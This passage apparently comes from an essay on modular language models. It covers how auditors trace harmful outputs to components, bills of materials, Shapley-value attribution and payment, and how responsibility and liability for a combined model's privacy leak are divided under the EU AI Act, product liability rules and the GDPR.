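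In a mixture-of-experts model, the difference between the two tests also includes the effect of any replacement expert the router selects, so the auditor should record which experts ran in each test.

The result also depends on which other components are on. In the invented case, adding the hospital's component to the base raises the harmful rate by 1 point, from 2% to 3%. Switching it off when the code component is also on lowers the rate by 7 points, from 10% to 3%. Both measurements are correct, so an audit report should state which components were on for each.

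When a model with 20 components gives a harmful answer, an auditor can look for the cause by switching components off in groups. If one component is responsible, the auditor can halve the number of possible components with each test and find it in at most five. Halving fails if the answer needs two components together, or if either of two could produce it alone. Delta debugging, which Andreas Zeller introduced for software in 1999, can find combinations of changes that cause a failure, but it usually takes more tests. Once the auditor has found a component, they can search its contributor's records instead of the institute's entire training data. Those records show where the component's text came from, but finding a matching document does not prove that the document caused the answer.

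Updates need less testing as well. If the institute tests single components and pairs, and the hospital replaces its component, the institute has to repeat only 20 of the 211 tests: one for the new component with the base and 19 for its pairs. If the institute instead tests a list of 12 approved configurations, it has to repeat only those that include the hospital's component. BAR's stable scores in other categories after an expert upgrade suggest that partial retesting can work, but BAR also retrains its router at each upgrade, so the institute should retest the configurations that use the new router. A change to the base affects every component, so the institute has to test them all again.

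### Bills of materials for AI

The institute needs an accurate list of parts to know which tests to repeat. In software, such a list is called a software bill of materials. It names each part of a program, its supplier and version, and the other parts it depends on, in a format that computers can read. When someone discovers a fault in a widely used part, companies can search their lists to see which products contain that part.

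The two main formats, CycloneDX and SPDX, now cover AI models. CycloneDX added machine-learning models in version 1.5 in 2023, and SPDX added profiles for AI models and datasets in version 3.0 in 2024. Developers can use them to record a model's training datasets, licences, earlier versions and test results. Many of the fields for this information are optional, and a program that creates the list from a model's web page can include only what the developer wrote there.

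The law does not yet require a complete list of this kind. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act is due to require bills of materials for products with digital parts from December 2027, but these need list only the software that a product uses directly. The EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of the models' training content, but one summary for a whole model would not show which component was trained on the newspaper.

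A modular model could have a much more informative list, with an entry for each component giving the file's hash, the contributor, the exact version of the base, the permitted uses and a link to the data records. The institute would also need an entry for each approved configuration, listing its components, its router settings or merging weights, and the results of tests on that exact combination. Without the configuration entries, an auditor could know every component and still have no evidence about how the model behaves.

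Software companies can also publish a statement, called a VEX document, about whether a known fault in one part affects their product. They may be able to show that it does not, for example because the program never runs the faulty code. The institute could say the same of a faulty component that is switched off, provided the component's data did not influence anything still running. If the component is on but the router gives it almost no weight, the institute would have to test the model in that configuration before saying so.

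## Who is responsible for what the combined model does

Premise 5 is that people can trace a harmful output to a component, and then to someone responsible for the harm. A bill of materials lists every component and its contributor, but it does not show which component produced a particular output or whether its contributor did anything wrong.

### Router weights and actual effects

In a mixture-of-experts model, the router gives each active expert a weight for every token, but these weights may not measure each expert's share of responsibility. If the hospital's expert has a weight of 0.65, it did not necessarily produce 65% of the answer.

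However, the layer multiplies each expert's output by its weight, and outputs differ in size. Suppose two experts both raise the score of a patient's name as the next word. The first, with a weight of 0.9 and an output of 2, adds 1.8, while the second, with a weight of 0.1 and an output of 30, adds 3. Singha and colleagues found a milder imbalance in trained models, where one expert's corrections were 1.58 times as large as another's.

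An expert with a large weight can also make no difference to the output. If the institute switches off the hospital's expert, the router selects a replacement, which might raise the name's score just as much. Each group of weights applies to only one layer. FlexOlmo has 32 layers, so its routers set 16,000 groups of weights while the model writes a 500-token answer. A small change in an early layer can alter which experts run in later ones. To find a component's effect, an auditor has to switch it off and measure what changes.

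### Leave-one-out and Shapley values

Suppose the institute tests how well its model answers questions about health news. The base model scores 40. It scores 50 with the hospital's component, still 40 with the newspaper's, and 60 with both. The newspaper's component apparently helps only when the hospital's component supplies the medical terms.

Leave-one-out attribution credits each component with the points the full model loses without it. The hospital's component gets 60 − 40 = 20 points and the newspaper's gets 60 − 50 = 10. These credits add up to 30 points, but the total gain is only 20. The extra 10 points come from the interaction between the components, which leave-one-out counts twice, once for each component.

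The Shapley value, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed in 1953 for dividing the gains of cooperation, avoids this. A component's Shapley value is its average contribution when the components are added one at a time, in every possible order.

| Order | Hospital's component adds | Newspaper's component adds |
|---|---|---|
| Hospital's first | 10 | 10 |
| Newspaper's first | 20 | 0 |
| Average | 15 | 5 |

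The shares now add up to 20. For a set $N$ of $n$ components, the share of component $i$ is

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\big[f(S \cup \{i\}) - f(S)\big]$$

where the fraction is the probability that exactly the components in $S$ come before $i$ in a random order.

When components overlap, leave-one-out gives them too little credit. Suppose two hospitals treat the same diseases. Either one's component alone raises the score from 40 to 60, and adding the other doesn't raise it further. Switching off just one component then changes nothing, so leave-one-out gives each zero credit, while the Shapley value gives each 10 points. BAR's safety scores show the same problem in a real model. If the other three experts count as a single component, the safety expert's Shapley value is 31.2 points, halfway between its credit when added last and its credit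 when added first.

With 20 components, leave-one-out takes 21 tests, one of the full model and one with each component off. An exact Shapley value requires testing all 1,048,576 configurations. The institute could estimate it from 100 random orders, which would take up to 1,902 tests, or 79 days at an hour per test. If a component's contribution typically varied by 5 points between orders, the estimate would be accurate to about half a point.

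Investigating a single harmful answer takes far less work. The auditor can keep the text fixed and compute how probable each configuration makes it. A transformer can score a finished text in one pass, so leave-one-out for 20 components takes 21 passes. The auditor should also have each configuration generate new answers, because a model might reveal the same secret in different words.

### Paying contributors by effect

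If the institute earned €20,000 from its health news service, the hospital would receive €15,000 and the newspaper €5,000 under Shapley values. Leave-one-out credits could not be used directly as payments, because at the same rate they would total €30,000, more than the institute earned.

Contributors using a scheme based on Shapley values would still have to agree on the test, because one with more questions about politics would favour the newspaper. They would also have to decide what to do about duplicates. One of the two similar hospitals could submit its component twice under different names. Each of the three components would then get a third of the gain, so that hospital's share would rise from a half to two thirds. Even without cheating, each new contributor with similar data lowers what the existing ones earn. The scheme also pays nothing for the base's 40 points, so the people who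 wrote the public text get no share.

Such a formula could work in a contract between a few contributors who know each other. Three components need only eight tests, and the parties must accept the rule but need not prove that it measures anyone's true contribution. With 20 contributors and frequent updates, a fixed licence fee would probably be simpler.

### Letting data owners choose which answers to support

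Payment does not give the newspaper any say over individual answers. OpenMined, an organisation founded by the researcher Andrew Trask, proposes attribution-based control to give data owners that say. Its 2025 position paper *AI's data scarcity problem can be solved through existing techniques* defines this as letting users choose which sources a prediction relies on and letting data owners choose which predictions their data supports. The hospital could then allow its data to be used to answer a clinic's question but refuse the same question from an insurance company.

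The paper attributes the lack of such control to two features of current AI. Owners lose control over data once someone else has a copy, and training adds contributions together so that nobody can separate them, just as a total of 7 could come from 1 and 6 or from 2 and 5. The paper proposes keeping widely shared knowledge, such as grammar, in a common network and each owner's specific knowledge in separate parts on the owner's computers. In one version OpenMined describes, the program searches the owners' documents. In another, each owner runs a local model and the program combines their predictions, much like a vote.

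The proposal is largely untested. The paper reports no experiments of its own and lists three assumptions that need testing: that networks can separate common from source-specific knowledge, divide the specific part by source, and combine those parts efficiently. It relies partly on results with handwritten digits, which are much simpler than language. It also cites RETRO, a model that searches a text database and matched GPT-3 with one twenty-fifth of the parameters. But RETRO's developers trained its parameters on the same collection that filled its database, so deleting a source from the database would not remove that source's influence.

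FlexOlmo partly supports the second and third assumptions, since its experts are separate files that work well together. Separate storage lets an owner refuse to take part in an answer, but it does not show how much each participating owner contributed, because every layer adds the active experts' outputs together.

The paper also claims that attribution-based control could give AI access to a million times as much data. Its own figures for text suggest a much smaller increase. People write about 55 quadrillion tokens a year, roughly 2,750 times the 20 trillion in the largest training sets, and many of those tokens are in private messages that the people who wrote them may never want to offer.

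Developers can also get more data by buying licences, using public and artificial text, or training on data that stays with its owners. The paper argues that each option either leaves control with the model's operator or will not provide enough data. For a newspaper with lawyers, though, a licence that bans certain uses may be good enough.

A more serious objection is that an owner has to know what a question is about before deciding whether to support it. The clinic's question might describe another patient, whom the hospital has no right to know about. Automatic rules could spare the hospital from reading every question, but somebody would have to write them and check that the software applies them properly. Owners could also use their control to distort answers. For example, a newspaper could refuse to support any answer about its own mistakes, and users might not notice that anything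 was missing.

This kind of control would also change who is responsible for a harmful output. A hospital that hands over a component and never sees the questions can reasonably say the institute is responsible, but a hospital that approved the question shared in the decision.

### Causing harm and answering for it

Suppose a pharmacist carelessly puts the wrong label on a bottle. A nurse checks the label and gives a patient the wrong drug. The nurse helped cause the harm but is not to blame for it, while the pharmacist is. The medical director never touched the bottle but is answerable, meaning the director has to explain what happened and prevent a repeat. The hospital may be liable, meaning it has to pay compensation.

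Leave-one-out and Shapley values measure only how much each component contributed to an outcome. In the invented case where the hospital's and the code host's components together raised the rate of harmful answers from 2% to 10%, leave-one-out assigns 7 points of the 8-point rise to each component, and the Shapley value assigns 4. Neither result means that the hospital deserves half the blame. Both calculations leave out the institute, although the rate would not have reached 10% if the institute had not run the two components together.

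In *Understanding accountability in algorithmic supply chains*, Cobbe, Veale and Singh (2023) treat accountability as an arrangement between people. Someone has to give an account of their actions to a forum, such as a regulator, which can impose consequences. Under this definition, an institute can be accountable for a combination of components before anybody knows whether it was at fault, because the forum needs the account to find out.

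### The problem of many hands

In 1980, the political philosopher Dennis Thompson described how hard it is to hold officials responsible when many of them contribute to a government decision. He called this the problem of many hands. Holding only the person at the top responsible can punish someone who knew nothing, while holding everyone responsible may leave no individual with a reason to act differently. Thompson argued for judging each official by what they contributed and whether they acted knowingly and freely.

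The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum applied the problem to computers in 1996. One of her examples was the Therac-25, a radiation machine that gave six patients massive overdoses, some of them fatal, between 1985 and 1987. Programmers had made errors, the manufacturer had removed hardware safeguards used in earlier machines, and its managers were slow to accept that the machine was at fault. Nissenbaum warned that people also excuse themselves by treating software faults as inevitable or by blaming the computer.

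Separate components could make it easier to assign responsibility. In a model trained on pooled data, nobody can say whose text led to a harmful sentence. In a modular model, each file has a known contributor, whose duties a contract can specify. The hospital might certify that it removed patients' names, and the institute might promise to test every configuration it offers. *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (Hopkins, Struckman and colleagues, 2025) argues that AI supply chains lack the modularity that helps people find and isolate faults elsewhere. Poor records make this worse, and the paper describes the result as a "nobody's fault" environment, in which every participant can plausibly blame another.

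But a modular model also involves more organisations. *No One to Blame* (2026) identifies nine kinds of condition that prevent accountability. One is that chains of cause and effect inside AI systems can't be traced, which separate components may help with. Another is gaps between organisations, which additional contributors may widen.

*Accountability Capture* (2025) examines how record-keeping requirements can reshape the oversight they are meant to support. An institute that has to log every component might focus on completing its logs and test few combinations, because an inspector can spot a missing log entry more easily than a missing test.

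### How developers pass responsibility along

Widder and Nafus (2022), in *Dislocated Accountabilities in the AI Supply Chain*, interviewed 27 people who build AI at companies, universities and open-source projects. The interviewees generally accepted that AI could cause harm but thought somebody else should deal with it. An engineer who had assembled translation software from existing parts did not take full responsibility for the underlying framework and thought final responsibility lay with the client. Another developer compared his work to making pipe-manufacturing equipment, where a buyer has turned the pipes into gun barrels. A technical lead on virtual-reality software for the defence industry was relieved that programme managers kept him away from customers.

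The same thing could easily happen with a modular language model. The hospital and the newspaper could each point to a component that had passed its tests, and the institute could point to their certificates. Parnas wanted to use modules to assign responsibility, but the interviews suggest that people can also use a module's boundary to limit what they feel responsible for.

Some interviewees did take responsibility beyond their own part. One team removed tools from its product that would have made it easier to turn face detection into facial recognition. Another kept putting off a project to track garment workers' movements until the client gave up. People seemed more willing to act when they knew who would use their work or feared for their own reputation. Widder and Nafus did not compare these developers with others who build whole systems themselves, so the interviews cannot show how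 much modularity contributed to the problem.

They suggest three remedies. Developers could attach documentation to each module and add to it as the module passes between organisations. Companies could strengthen the connections between modules, for example by writing duties into contracts and routinely asking suppliers how they got their data. Or developers could give up modularity and build each system together with the people it affects. Stronger connections seem the best fit for a model with separate components, because the institute deals directly with every contributor and can refuse a component if its owner won't answer questions.

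Even so, the institute cannot see the whole chain. Cobbe and colleagues use the term "accountability horizon" for the point beyond which an organisation no longer knows who is involved, usually one or two steps away. The institute knows the hospital and the clinic, but it may not know the company that removed the names from the letters, and it does not know everyone who reads the clinic's reports. Cobbe and colleagues argue that risk assessments often fail because nobody knows enough about both how a system was built and how people use it.

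They also found that AI companies use contracts to keep control of their services while disclaiming legal responsibility for what customers do with them. Nissenbaum had noticed much the same in 1990s software licences. An institute could write similar terms for its contributors and clinics, who might have to accept them to get access to the model. Clear contracts therefore help only if the party with the most control accepts matching duties.

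### When two sound components reveal a patient

The case of the injured cyclist is a good test of both views. Suppose a clinic employee asks the model about the accident, and the model combines the hospital's nameless letter with the newspaper's report to give the cyclist's name and medical history. Each component had passed its own tests, and switching off either one stops the leak.

*Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) points out that a risk may come from the interaction of several suppliers' technologies and appear only when someone uses the finished system. It proposes allocating responsibility according to each party's contribution, knowledge, control and ability to prevent harm. The parties involved in a combined model differ greatly in these respects.

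| Party | Contribution | What it could know | What it could have done |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital | Supplied the medical details | A letter described a rare injury | Remove rare details or warn the institute |
| Newspaper | Supplied the name | Its archive names accident victims | Very little, since the report was already public |
| Institute | Combined the components | The model had learned from both medical letters and local news | Test the pair, forbid it or filter the answers |
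| Clinic | Chose the configuration and asked the question | What its staff wanted to use the model for | Leave the newspaper's component off |

The integrator, meaning whoever combines the components and offers the result to others, should be the first to answer for what the combined model does. Here that is the institute, which decided which combinations to allow and could test them before any clinic used them. It also had good reason to expect this kind of leak. In the 1990s, the computer scientist Latanya Sweeney identified the hospital records of the governor of Massachusetts by comparing supposedly anonymous medical data with a public list of voters.

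The institute never saw the letters and could not know about the cyclist, but it could still have arranged a check for whether the combined model could name patients. It could have sent the newspaper's component to the hospital and asked the hospital to test the two together on its own computers, so the letters would not have had to leave the building.

Putting the integrator first would make contributors careless only if the institute's duty replaced theirs. The hospital should still answer for its claim that the letters were anonymous. A letter about a rare injury may never have been anonymous, because a neighbour who read both the letter and the newspaper could have made the same connection, so the hospital's component may have been unsound on its own. The model did make the connection much easier, by making it for someone who had never seen the letter.

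The burden on the institute is a harder objection to answer. A public body that is responsible for every combination will offer fewer of them, and some clinics will have to do without a useful one. That is a loss, but the alternative is to leave the risk with patients, who can neither test the model nor refuse a particular combination. The contributors could share the cost of testing through their contracts.

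The clinic's responsibility depends on how much it controlled. If it used a configuration the institute had approved, it should answer mainly for its own use of the model and for reporting the leak. If it downloaded the components and combined them itself, it was the integrator and should answer first. If its employee deliberately tried to identify patients, the employee also deserves blame.

Perhaps nobody does. Suppose the institute and the hospital tested carefully, and the leak appeared only with a very unusual question. The institute should still explain what happened, stop the combination from running and make sure the patient is compensated. It should not decide alone whether its test was careful enough, because it benefits from offering more combinations. *What's my role?* (2024), which concerns safety-critical AI, discusses a proposal to set up separate oversight bodies and give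 conflicting responsibilities to different organisations. Under such an arrangement, an outside auditor could review the institute's list of approved configurations.

### Duties under the EU's AI Act

The AI Act places duties on the provider of a general-purpose AI model, meaning whoever develops the model, or has it developed, and puts it on the market under their own name. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, providers must document the model, inform companies that build on it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Providers of some free, open-source models do not have to supply the documentation but still need the policy and the summary.

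The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) cover models that different organisations develop for a consortium, which then puts them on the market. The provider is usually the consortium's coordinator but may be the consortium itself. The institute's case is much like this, so the institute would normally have a provider's duties for the combined model. A clinic that builds the model into its own product may become the provider of that AI system, with separate duties.

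A small modular model may fall outside these rules. The Commission's rough test for a general-purpose model is that it can generate language, images or video and took more than $10^{23}$ calculations to train. The guidelines give a common estimate for the number of calculations:

$$C \approx 6PD$$

Here $P$ is the number of parameters and $D$ the number of training tokens. For FlexOlmo's public model, this gives $6 \times 7 \times 10^{9} \times 10^{12} = 4.2 \times 10^{22}$. The seven experts add at most about $2.4 \times 10^{22}$, so the whole model stays below the threshold. But the test is only a guide, and a smaller model may still count if it can do a wide range of tasks.

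The Commission has a separate test for people who modify someone else's model. They become the provider of the modified model only if the change is significant, which usually means it took more than a third of the computation used to train the original. Suppose the institute's base was the smaller Olmo 3 model, whose main training stage took about $2.5 \times 10^{23}$ calculations. Training a FlexOlmo-sized expert on the hospital's letters would take at most about 1.4% of that, so the hospital would not become a provider just by contributing one.

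About 25 such experts would together exceed a third. If the institute had taken the base from another developer, it is unclear whether the institute would have to count the computation other people used to train their components. The European Commission counts the computation used to train merged weights when it assesses whether a model is powerful enough for the Act's strictest rules, but it does not explicitly apply this to the one-third test. A modifier that becomes a provider has to document only its own changes and new training data.

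Cobbe and colleagues criticised the draft Act because they feared it would make customers responsible for how a model was developed, while the company that controlled the development had no duties. The final Act partly answers this criticism by giving model providers duties of their own. For high-risk systems, such as many medical ones, Article 25 also requires a written agreement between the system's provider and its component suppliers, covering the information and technical access the provider needs. Suppliers who publish components under a free, open-source licence are exempt, unless the component is a general-purpose model.

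The Commission has been able to enforce the rules for model providers since 2 August 2026 (Euronews, *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?*, 2026). In June, the EU agreed the Digital Omnibus, its first major changes to how the Act applies. According to ALFIE's *EU AI Act implementation*, the changes delay some requirements, simplify compliance for smaller organisations and ban AI that produces intimate images of people without their consent. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, calls them more cosmetic than real. None of the changes ALFIE describes would settle who is responsible for a harmful combination of components.

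### Compensation for the patient

The Commission's guidelines do not cover liability. New EU product liability rules will apply to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. They treat software as a product and make its manufacturer liable for harm from a defect, even if the manufacturer was not careless. The maker of a defective component can be liable alongside the maker of the whole product if the component made the product defective. No court has yet decided whether a file of model weights counts as a component under these rules.

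The rules address interaction between products more directly than the AI Act does. A court deciding whether a product is defective must consider the foreseeable effects of other products that people are likely to use with it. A component maker can escape liability by proving that the defect came from the design of the larger product. The hospital could therefore argue that its component was safe until the institute combined it with the newspaper's. If both were liable, the patient could claim the full amount from either.

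The cyclist might still get nothing under these rules. They cover death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property and the loss of private data files, but not a loss of privacy in itself. They also exclude free, open-source software supplied outside any commercial activity, and a public institute's components could fall under that exclusion.

Data protection law would probably help more. Article 82 of the GDPR covers distress as well as financial loss, and it applies to controllers, the organisations that decide why and how to use personal data. Cobbe and colleagues note that the EU's Court of Justice has treated several organisations as controllers of the same chain of processing, including some that never had access to the data. The hospital, the institute and the clinic could all be controllers, each for the steps it influenced. Any controller involved in the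 unlawful use that harmed the cyclist is liable to him for all of the damage, unless it proves it was not responsible in any way. A controller that pays can then recover part of the money from the others.

This arrangement suits a modular model well because the patient does not have to work out which component revealed what, which would often be difficult. According to the legal scholarship site Jotwell's review of the paper by Cobbe and colleagues, the way algorithmic supply chains work makes it hard to identify which participant caused a given result. The records of components, tests and certificates then matter mainly when the organisations divide the cost among themselves. If the hospital had certified its letters as anonymous without checking for rare injuries, the institute could use that certificate to recover part of what it had paid. If the hospital had warned the institute not to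 run its component with local news, the institute would probably have to bear most of the cost.
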